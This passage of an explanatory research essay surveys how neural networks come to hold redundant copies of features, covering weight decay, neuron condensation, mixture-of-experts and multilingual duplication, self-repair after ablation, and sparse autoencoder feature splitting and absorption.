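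*The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) proves that splitting an optimal network's units in this way always gives another optimal network. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) shows the reverse, that merging units with parallel incoming weights and outgoing weights of the same sign leaves the network optimal. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) extends output-preserving splitting to deeper networks. Weight decay on its own therefore favors neither creating duplicates of this kind nor removing them.

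Weight decay affects how existing duplicates divide their total outgoing weight. In the earlier example of two identical units with outgoing weights of 50 and −49, the squares add up to 4,901. Two weights of ½ give the same output, and their squares add up to only ½. If the incoming weights stay fixed, weight decay therefore pushes the pair towards equal weights. Losing either unit then halves the signal, whereas losing the unit with weight −49 would have made it fifty times too large. This may partly explain why Doimo and colleagues' clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay.

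The argument that duplicates cost nothing doesn't carry over to every current language model. The six that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined use gated units, which multiply two readings of the input:

a · SiLU(g · x) · (u · x).

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If we treat it as a ReLU, the strength c of the contribution is the product of three lengths, ‖a‖‖g‖‖u‖, and the smallest possible penalty is (3/2)c^(2/3). Splitting the unit into n equal parts multiplies this minimum by n^(1/3), so it is 26% higher for two units than for one, and 115% higher for ten. Weight decay should therefore discourage exact duplicates of gated units. The calculation is approximate because SiLU differs from ReLU near zero and the optimisers used for language models apply weight decay in a slightly different form.

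### Neurons that line up early in training

Duplicates can also form because many neurons receive the same instructions. When the starting weights are very small, the network's output is close to zero, so its error on each training example is roughly the negative of the target yᵢ. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight then turns its incoming direction v, a vector of length 1, so as to increase

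C(v) = Σ yᵢ · ReLU(v · xᵢ),

which measures how well its activation matches the targets. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight turns so as to decrease it. C is the same function for every neuron in the layer, because none of them yet has enough influence on the output to change the others' errors. If C has only a few peaks and the layer has hundreds of neurons, many of them end up pointing in the same direction.

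Researchers call this *condensation*. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) proves a version of it for ReLU networks. If the starting weights are small enough, the neurons turn towards a few key directions while they are still tiny. Some neurons instead stop responding to any training examples and never move again.

The groups don't all last. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) describe a network with 100 hidden neurons that learned a curve made of four ReLU pieces. Its neurons gathered around a few directions, and the number of directions grew as training continued. Presumably, once the first groups have fitted part of the curve, the remaining error has peaks elsewhere. RoyChowdhury and colleagues saw a similar sequence in their 500-unit layer. The incoming weights started nearly at right angles to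 each other, formed groups during the first sharp fall in the loss, and then gradually became more distinct. Some similarity survives to the end of training in larger networks, too. Xu and colleagues found clear groups in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, but not in the first.

This mechanism does not operate when a wide network starts with large weights, because the network can fit its training data while its neurons barely change direction. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, by Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), shows that weight decay can cause condensation later. They trained 200 neurons on four data points. After 447 passes, the network fitted the points closely, but the neurons still pointed in many directions. Weight decay then shrank the neurons' contributions until they levelled off at around 16,000 passes. By 80,000 passes, the active neurons had formed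 tight groups, and the learned curve was much closer to the correct one.

Weight decay in a ReLU network penalises the sum of the strengths of the neurons' contributions, which usually favours a solution with few distinct directions. This is compatible with the splitting argument because the penalty doesn't limit how many neurons share each direction. A wide network can therefore reach such a solution with most of its neurons duplicated.

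It is less clear how much condensation happens in language models. Xu and colleagues also trained a small transformer to apply pairs of simple operations. With strong weight decay, many rows of the weight matrices that direct its attention became nearly parallel, and the model did much better on combinations of operations missing from its training data. Without weight decay, the rows did not line up. But these are small models on artificial tasks, and the theory mostly covers networks with a single hidden layer. Casper and colleagues' image classifiers don't fit the theory neatly, because the ones with larger starting weights developed more strongly correlated units.

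### Experts and languages that learn the same thing separately

A network can also learn the same feature twice because different parts of it receive different inputs. The clearest example is a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer in which each layer has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts in a layer share no weights, so if two of them need the same feature for their tokens, each has to learn it separately unless an earlier layer has already computed it.

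How the router distributes tokens affects how often experts duplicate each other. Developers usually add a loss that spreads tokens about evenly across the experts. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) found that redundancy between experts rose during most of training under this loss, because many experts were receiving similar tokens. With this loss, the paper's redundancy score was almost the same in its two models, 0.0241 in the larger and 0.0255 in the smaller. A router that kept similar tokens together reduced these scores to 0.0028 and 0.0044. It also improved perplexity slightly, from 8.52 to 8.30 in the larger model, so the duplication was probably wasting capacity.

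Zhou and colleagues measured how much the neurons such models use differ between subjects. For areas such as mathematics, medicine and code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the output. Two samples of text from the same area gave sets that overlapped by 58% to 74%, while sets from different areas overlapped by 15% to 24%. When the same kind of content came as multiple-choice questions instead of text to continue, the overlap between the two formats averaged 35%. These figures are consistent with a lot of duplication, but they don't measure it directly. The neurons for medicine and the neurons for mathematics may each include a detector for false statements, or they may do different things.

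Experiments with two languages provide better evidence. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about two million parameters on invented facts, such as where a person was born. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages that shared names, cities and years but no other words. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. Every model could complete almost all facts in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

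Transfer between languages depended on whether a model represented the same fact similarly in both. Blum and colleagues divided the average similarity between languages by the average similarity within one language, and this ratio had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages. Models tended to form separate representations when the language of a sentence was easy to recognise and helped predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model gains by learning to identify the language before it learns individual facts. When the team added new facts that made each answer equally common in both languages, transfer improved, even though no additional facts appeared in both.

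A bilingual model with separate representations for each language has to learn a fact twice if it appears in both. The two versions are nearly separable copies, since different behaviour depends on each and training on one language does little to improve the other. Editing the fact in one language and checking whether the model's answer changes in the other would test this directly.

Large language models have a milder form of the same problem. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models in 13 languages on 10,000 facts about countries and found that they often recalled a fact in one language but not in another. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), recall in the open model OLMo-7B depends mainly on how often a fact appears in the training text, although some facts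 that are rare in other languages transfer from English.

Such failures don't necessarily mean that the model stores a separate copy of everything for each language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that in two models, the representations of a fact in different languages become more alike from the early to the middle layers. The models then convert the result into the language of the question. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found only 540 latents specific to one language among two million in Llama 3.2 1B. This suggests limited separation between languages, but the count doesn't show whether any two of those latents represent the same concept.

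Languages seem to share more features as training continues. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared versions of BLOOM, a multilingual model, from different points in its training, and listed the ten features with the most influence on grammatical agreement in each language. The lists overlapped more after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although the model did about equally well on the task at both points. Hindi and Arabic stayed more separate, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation.

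The evidence on model size is less consistent:

- Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, compared how five models represent the same reasoning problems in English, Chinese and French. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.75 for GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, and 0.81 and 0.84 for Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion. But Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the five, scored 0.84, below Mistral-7B at 0.87.
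- *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found that the overlap between grammar circuits in different languages rises with size in some model families and changes little in others.
- In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma models shared about 90% of their features across languages, while in Qwen models the share increased with depth.

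Larger models often share more between languages, but the model family, and probably its training data, can matter as much as size. The tendency also may not extend to everything a model learns. When Yuan and Su replaced the activations for a problem in mathematical notation with those for the same problem in English, 65% to 73% of the model's top ten predictions stayed the same. When the target was Python code instead of mathematical notation, only 16% to 22% did.

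### The room that a copy takes up

Limited width works against all of these causes, because whatever a network uses for a copy is no longer available for something else. The conflict is visible even with dropout. Mianjy and colleagues worked out what dropout does to a linear network that has to reproduce several quantities of different strengths. With c = (1 − q)/q and width r, the network keeps the weakest of k quantities only if its strength is greater than

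c·k·s̄ / (r + c·k),

where s̄ is the average strength of all k. Take two quantities with strengths of 1 and 0.2, and let dropout switch off half the units. At a width of 2, the threshold is 0.3 and the weaker quantity disappears. At a width of 20, the threshold is 0.05 and the network can keep both.

Experiments on small nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, fitted SAEs to networks with 16 to 128 hidden units and estimated the effective number of features as

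F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activity. Four equally active latents give F = 4, and rarely active ones add little. As dropout increased, F fell by up to half, most sharply in the narrow networks, and accuracy fell with it. The team's explanation is that each feature had to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which left room for fewer features.

Under superposition, every additional direction makes the others harder to read. If feature j has value fⱼ and a direction wⱼ of length 1, a readout along wᵢ gives

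wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. For random directions in m dimensions, the square of wᵢ · wⱼ is 1/m on average. With d features that each have the value 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise, the interference therefore has a mean square of about pd/m.

If a second direction w′ carries the same value f as w on every input, the two act as one feature with a longer direction, since f·w + f·w′ = f·(w + w′). This longer direction interferes with other features about twice as much as w alone, and the network could have made the signal just as strong by lengthening w. The copy becomes a separate feature only if the two values can differ on some inputs, and it then needs room like any other feature. According to Shi and colleagues, the width a single linear map needs to read back every combination of active features grows nearly with the square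 of their number. Giving every feature a separable copy would then require almost four times the width, though nonlinear methods can need only about twice as much.

Duplicating one feature adds much less interference than duplicating all of them. Suppose a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions holds 40,000 features, each active on 1% of tokens. The interference on each readout is then about 0.1. Copying all the features would raise it to about 0.2, while copying only one would add 0.000002. Finite width therefore prevents a network from duplicating everything, but it does little to prevent a second copy of one concept, such as truth, if anything in training favors it.

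## Do spare parts take over when one is removed?

The six neurons that handle "an" are all active at once, so removing one leaves the other five active. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the network change their output after an earlier part is removed. Researchers first took this as a sign that networks contain spare parts. More recent measurements suggest that much of the effect comes from parts that were counteracting the missing one and now have less to counteract.

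### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Three attention heads, which the team called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its *logit*, the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads, mostly in later layers, raised the logit of "Mary" instead, so the team called them backup name movers.

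*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much the backups compensate. In the intact model, the logit of "Mary" is 2.57 higher than that of "John", and removing all three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. The lead also fell sharply when the researchers removed the name movers but held the heads their method picked out at their normal outputs, so changes in those heads produce much of the compensation.

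The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. When the researchers removed the name movers, their method scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they instead removed other groups of three heads at a similar depth, whose removal did similar damage, the score was about 0.40.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backups. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts.

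The researchers compared how far the top prediction's logit fell when they ablated a layer with that layer's *direct effect*, the amount its output adds to the logit if nothing else changes. The logit usually fell by less than the direct effect. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It was strongest in the middle layers, where later parts of the network made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

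Another part of the compensation came from late MLPs. Many of them normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and they lowered it less after an ablation. The MLPs' share of the response was larger when the ablated layer was later. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation followed damage most closely, nearly all of it came from these MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny network whose output is x + f, where x normally equals some input u. If f is always −x, the output is zero with or without x. If f is zero while x is intact and equals u when x is missing, the output is u in both cases. Deleting x changes the output of neither network, but only in the second does f have its own access to u.

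### Two kinds of repair that need no spare part

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task. They ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using a million tokens of text for most models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair.

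Many heads in later layers showed some repair when removed, but it was rarely complete on average. The amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost no repair, and on others it exceeded the damage, so the model predicted better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all this and identified two that contribute.

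One is the final normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If d is the head's direct effect and its replacement contributes nothing, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit − (S/S′) · d.

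Suppose the logit is 15, d is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

The other mechanism is *anti-erasure*, in which a later component only stops cancelling the removed component's signal. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, which looks like 0.7x of repair.

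In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head just before the last MLP layer and looked at the neuron that did the most repair on each token. In most cases, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. A few neurons could account for a lot of the repair. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons do this changes with the text. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

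### What happens as a signal weakens gradually

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that most apparent self-repair has a single explanation, similar to anti-erasure. An ordinary ablation gives only one measurement before the removal and one after, which can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a unit that was responding to the removed part all along. The experiment therefore varies the strength of the signal.

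The researchers had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite truth value, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Italy". The researchers measured the *margin*, the logit of the correct verdict minus that of the wrong one, averaged over spellings such as "True" and "true". They used only pairs that the model classified correctly.

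In each model, one or two MLP neurons, the *core*, had a disproportionately large effect. Replacing the core's activations on a statement with those on its partner lowered the combined margin for the true statement and its false partner by 53% to 57%. In Mistral-7B, changing two neurons lowered this margin from 11.59 to 5.03.

This swap removes the correct signal and also inserts the wrong one. If the margin falls steadily as the signal changes from correct to wrong, removing the signal alone would reduce the margin by about half as much, or roughly a quarter of the total. The core neurons also directly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "false", so they may be only the part of the model's representation of truth that turns a judgement into a word.

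To vary the signal, the researchers set a core neuron to

m − ½λ(a′ − a),

where a is its activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner, and m is the midpoint between them. The *dose* λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron has the same activation for both statements, and −1 after a full swap. If a = 4 and a′ = −2, the midpoint is 1, and λ = ½ gives an activation of 2.5. Deleting this neuron by setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −⅓, so it removes the signal and adds some of the opposite one. The same deletion gives a different dose on each statement, which probably explains some of the noise in earlier studies.

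The researchers then examined 81 directions in later parts of the four models, 54 of them single MLP neurons. They had chosen these directions from the weights alone, because each raises or lowers the logits of words for truth or falsity. At each dose, they replaced a direction's activation with the value it would have on the partner statement and measured how far the margin fell. This is the direction's contribution E, which is positive if it supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses from −1 to 1, the contributions were close to a straight line,

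E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how the direction's contribution changes with the core's signal, and *own* is the contribution that remains when the core carries no information about truth. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. For 52 of these, which the paper calls *counterweights*, γ was negative, so their contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. The contribution of the other 16, which it calls *relays*, falls as the core's signal weakens. These proportions apply only to directions selected in this way.

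Neuron 8,773 in the last layer of Mistral-7B is an example of a counterweight. For true statements, its fitted values are own = −0.404 and γ = −0.399. The line therefore predicts a contribution of −0.803 in the intact model and −0.404 with the core at its midpoint. A researcher who compared only these two states would record 0.4 logits of self-repair, although the neuron pushes towards the wrong verdict in both.

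| Dose λ | Contribution predicted by the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (full swap) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

At doses below −1, the core pushes hard towards the wrong verdict. The neuron still opposes the core, so it now pushes towards the correct verdict. It can do this without a separate record of whether the statement is true. The response eventually levels off, and the paper claims the linear law only for doses between −1 and 1.

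The researchers fitted the line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. For neuron 8,773, the largest miss was 2.1% of the range of its measured contributions, and the median across all directions was 9%. A slightly curved line predicts these intermediate points better, so the law is only approximate. Still, the gradual response is hard to reconcile with a backup that stays off until the signal disappears. Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons the researchers checked. The same counterweights appeared in versions of the models without instruction training.

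### A counterweight can still supply the answer

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also applies the method to GPT-2 Small. The researchers varied two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the linear law, all with negative slopes, and the paper lists five of them as backup name movers. The researchers conclude that this backup behaviour was the release of a connection already active in the intact model.

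This conclusion goes too far if it means that the heads have no spare capacity. One of the seven is the third name mover, which raises the correct name's logit in the intact model. Its slope is −0.055, so its contribution grows as the other two name movers weaken. A head with a negative slope can therefore support the correct answer. The paper calls the third name mover a counterweight, along with the head that has the steepest slope (−0.886), which instead lowers the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict.

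The value of *own* helps to separate them. Neuron 8,773 has a negative *own*, so it opposes the correct verdict even without a signal from the core. But neuron 4,907 in layer 24, also in Mistral, has *own* = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 with the core at its midpoint. It does almost nothing until the core's signal weakens, and then it supports the correct verdict using information from elsewhere in the network. It behaves as a backup would, though a very weak one. About a third of the 52 counterweights have a positive *own*, and most of those values are even smaller.

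Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of repair in the same network. They gave models the task with Mary and John and removed the heads that retrieve the correct name. They then divided the repair exactly into three parts:

- heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppress it less
- changes in all the other heads and MLPs, which they call the backup response
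- rescaling by the final normalisation

When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from the backup response, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and 0.14 from normalisation. Suppression heads therefore cannot explain all of the repair. The backup response isn't purely replacement, because it includes any neurons that cancel less of the signal after the removal.

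Repair was much weaker in larger Pythia models. When enough heads were removed to take away 0.5 logits of direct effect, repair more than made up for the loss in the model with 410 million parameters, but restored only about 0.12 logits in the one with 12 billion. Suppression heads normally subtract 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger, so the larger one has less suppression to release. The net response of other attention heads also shrank, from about 80% of what was left to repair in the smaller model to about 9% in the larger. Even so, preventing selected heads from responding made the damage worse at every model size.

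Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models need suppression because they overshoot. In the four smallest Pythia models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, while in the two largest it is highest at the output. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together during training, though this doesn't show that one causes the other. If the suggestion is right, suppression is an ordinary part of making a prediction, and the apparent repair when a part is removed is a side effect.

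### Which cases involve a copy?

When one part is removed and another compensates, the second is not necessarily a copy of the first. It may only be subtracting less than before, which does not supply the missing information. If it adds more than before, it may have its own access to that information, or it may be able to carry out the same step on shared information.

| Part that responds | Change after the removal | Evidence of a replacement |
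|---|---|---|
| Final normalisation | Enlarges all remaining contributions | None |
| Late MLPs in Chinchilla and anti-erasure neurons | Cancel less of the signal | None |
| Suppression heads in GPT-2 and Pythia | Lower the correct name's logit less | None |
| Neuron 8,773 in Mistral-7B | Opposes the correct verdict less | None |
| Neuron 4,907 in Mistral-7B | Starts to support the correct verdict | Some, but the effect is tiny |
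| Attention layer 20 in Chinchilla | Raises the top prediction's logit more | Some, but its source of information is unknown |
| Backup name movers in GPT-2 Small | Raise the correct name's logit more | Good evidence that they can do the same step |

The evidence for backup name movers is the strongest because they can move names even in an undamaged model. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes do this in ordinary text. They also did so when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the main name movers read. One possible explanation is that each layer improves on the model's current prediction, so a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. This can't apply to every head, since the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of some heads that handle basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token.

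A backup head therefore duplicates the step of copying a name to the output, but not necessarily the information about which name is correct. If the original and backup heads read that information from the same place in the residual stream, changing it there would cause errors in both, and they would fail the second test for a separable copy. They come closer to passing the third test than they would if the backup heads were fully dormant, because on some text the backup heads copy names without any ablation.

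It is still unclear whether networks contain parts that do nothing until damage occurs, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does not rule them out. All of these experiments measure repair at the model's output. McGrath and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a network restores missing features as well as logits. For a concept such as truth, testing this would require removing its representation from one layer and checking whether later layers rebuild it from a source that the removal left intact.

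## Do sparse autoencoders find duplicates or create them?

Ablation reveals a redundant component only if researchers already suspect which component to remove. They can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features in an intact network, but its dictionary often contains several latents for what looks like one concept. The network may hold several representations of that concept, or the SAE may have split a single one. In artificial data, where researchers choose the true features, they can see directly which of these happened. In a language model, they have to compare the latents with the results of a probe or an intervention.

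Neither the reconstruction error nor the activity penalty in an SAE's training objective measures how many latents share a concept. Replacing one latent with two that have the same direction and half the activation each leaves both terms unchanged. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k most active latents on each input, the pair is worse than a single latent because it fills two of the k places. An SAE therefore gains nothing from exact duplicates that are active together, but it can gain a lot from latents that share a concept and activate on different inputs.

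### One feature, many latents

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. A year later, Adly Templeton found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. The base64 case looks like feature splitting, but the chemical element latents seem to capture information that the smaller SAE missed.

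In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to distinguish latents that add information from latents that duplicate it. They fitted SAEs of different sizes to the same layer of GPT-2 Small and added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the combined SAE is adding the same information twice. Latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction.

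By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on inputs where this latent is active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. The other 879 latents, more than half of the larger SAE's total, each resembled at least one of the 768 in the smaller SAE, so they mostly represented features it had already learned.

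Some of the larger SAE's latents each resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, three for colours and three for shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). Three of the nine latents now involve blue, although the network has only one feature for blue.

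To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the team fitted a second SAE to the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, words starting with E and a few others. Given descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. Although the components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, the results show that latents can resemble each other because they share components.

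*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports splitting that is harder to interpret. The paper uses the sentences about Mary and John, in which the name the model should predict comes either first or second. One of GPT-2's name mover heads depends on this binary property, but SAEs trained on that head's activations split it among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences that had no clear meaning and overlapped little with the other latents' sets.

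The team reproduced the effect in artificial data. Each data point is

x = ±μ + noise,

where μ is a fixed vector of length 2 in 100 dimensions, the sign is a coin flip, and the noise has a variance of 1 in every dimension. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing along μ and the other along −μ. When an SAE had only two latents, training did find this pair for a range of sparsity penalties.

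They then built a random dictionary without any training. They drew 1,000 encoder vectors at random from a scaled-down version of the same data, normalized those vectors to length 1 for the decoder directions, and tuned only the scale. For every sparsity penalty they tried, this dictionary had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two latents. They estimated both losses for unlimited data, so a larger training set would not give the natural two-latent dictionary the lower loss. The SAEs they trained with many latents also spread activity across many of those latents.

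The likely reason is that most of x's squared length comes from noise. That squared length averages 100 + 4 = 104, of which only 1 + 4 = 5 lies along μ, so two latents pointing along μ and −μ can reconstruct at most about 5% of the total. A thousand scattered latents can also reconstruct some of the noise, which improves the objective.

In the artificial data, the method clearly creates the extra latents. This is less certain in GPT-2, because variation that looks like noise to a researcher may be information the model uses. Makelov and colleagues also caution that a property people find natural may not be part of the sparsest description of the network's activations.

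### How a general latent develops gaps

Feature absorption affects pairs of concepts in which one implies the other. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short".

Let f₁ and f₂ be orthogonal unit vectors representing the general and specific features. A share p₁₁ of inputs has both features, a share p₁₀ has only the general one, and no input has only the specific one. The amount of absorption is δ, which ranges from 0 to 1. The general latent has encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁. The specific latent has encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

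| Input | General latent | Specific latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average activity is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

which falls from 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ without absorption to p₁₁ + p₁₀ with full absorption. If p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.2, it falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The SAE reconstructs every input as well as before, but the general latent is now silent on a third of the inputs that it seems to describe.

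The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer as it absorbs f₁. If the SAE keeps all directions at length 1, as most do, the latent's activation has to grow instead. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, use this version of the calculation, in which the average activity is

p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀.

In the example, it falls from 0.4 to 0.34, a reduction of 15% instead of 25%. Full absorption still lowers it the most. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors absorption, since using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

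Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a small experiment with four true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made a single change, allowing one feature to occur only when another did. The latent for the more general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of the two features' directions.

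A general latent can weaken even when the specific feature does not always imply the general one. When 95% of the inputs with the specific feature also had the general one, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that had both. A latent for true statements could therefore respond weakly, or not at all, to true statements about cities if another latent covers those.

### The missing "short" in Gemma-2-2B

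The same team looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the best matching latent in each of the SAEs Google DeepMind had released for this model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. No SAE did as well as the probes. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words.

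In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6,510 looks like a good detector for words starting with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1. But it does not activate on "short". Latent 1,085, which responds to "short" in various spellings, activates instead.

The direction of latent 1,085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1,085 is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other words, so the two add similar amounts of the S direction.

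To check whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers set each latent to zero and measured how far the correct letter's logit fell relative to the average of the other letters. Removing latent 1,085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1,085 and repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect, so the latent's small S component was responsible for the drop.

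The probe detects the first letter of "short" along the same direction that it uses for other words starting with S. Gemma's own representation therefore seems to treat "short" like those other words, and the exception comes from how the SAE splits the information among its latents. A researcher who relied on the main latent would wrongly conclude that the model stores the first letter of "short" somewhere else.

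A concept can be split between latents without leaving a gap. In layer 0, one latent responds to words with a lowercase "l" and another to words with a capital "L". A probe using both has an F1 score about 0.08 higher than a probe using only one. For letters without such a split, a second latent adds less than 0.01. Anyone who finds both "L" latents can combine them, whereas a list of exceptions like "short" may be very long.

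Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of clear cases of absorption divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as a clear case if none of the main latents for its letter activate and a single other latent, whose direction partly matches the probe's, has an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, including some for Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied a lot between letters, but it had no obvious pattern across layers.

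These rates are probably too low. The metric misses words on which the main latent is only weakened and words for which several latents absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then Gemma's attention heads have moved the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the original word no longer affects the answer. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples, although a range of values reportedly gives similar results. Spelling also makes it unusually easy to tell which inputs a latent has missed. This is harder for a concept such as truth.

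### Latents that share a direction but not their inputs

Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern, *sharding*, in which latents add nearly the same direction but respond to different inputs. Instead of one latent for colour, an SAE might have one for colour in some contexts and another for colour in the rest. Only one is active at a time, so the SAE stays sparse. Some training objectives also penalise latents that are never active, and sharding puts these latents to use.

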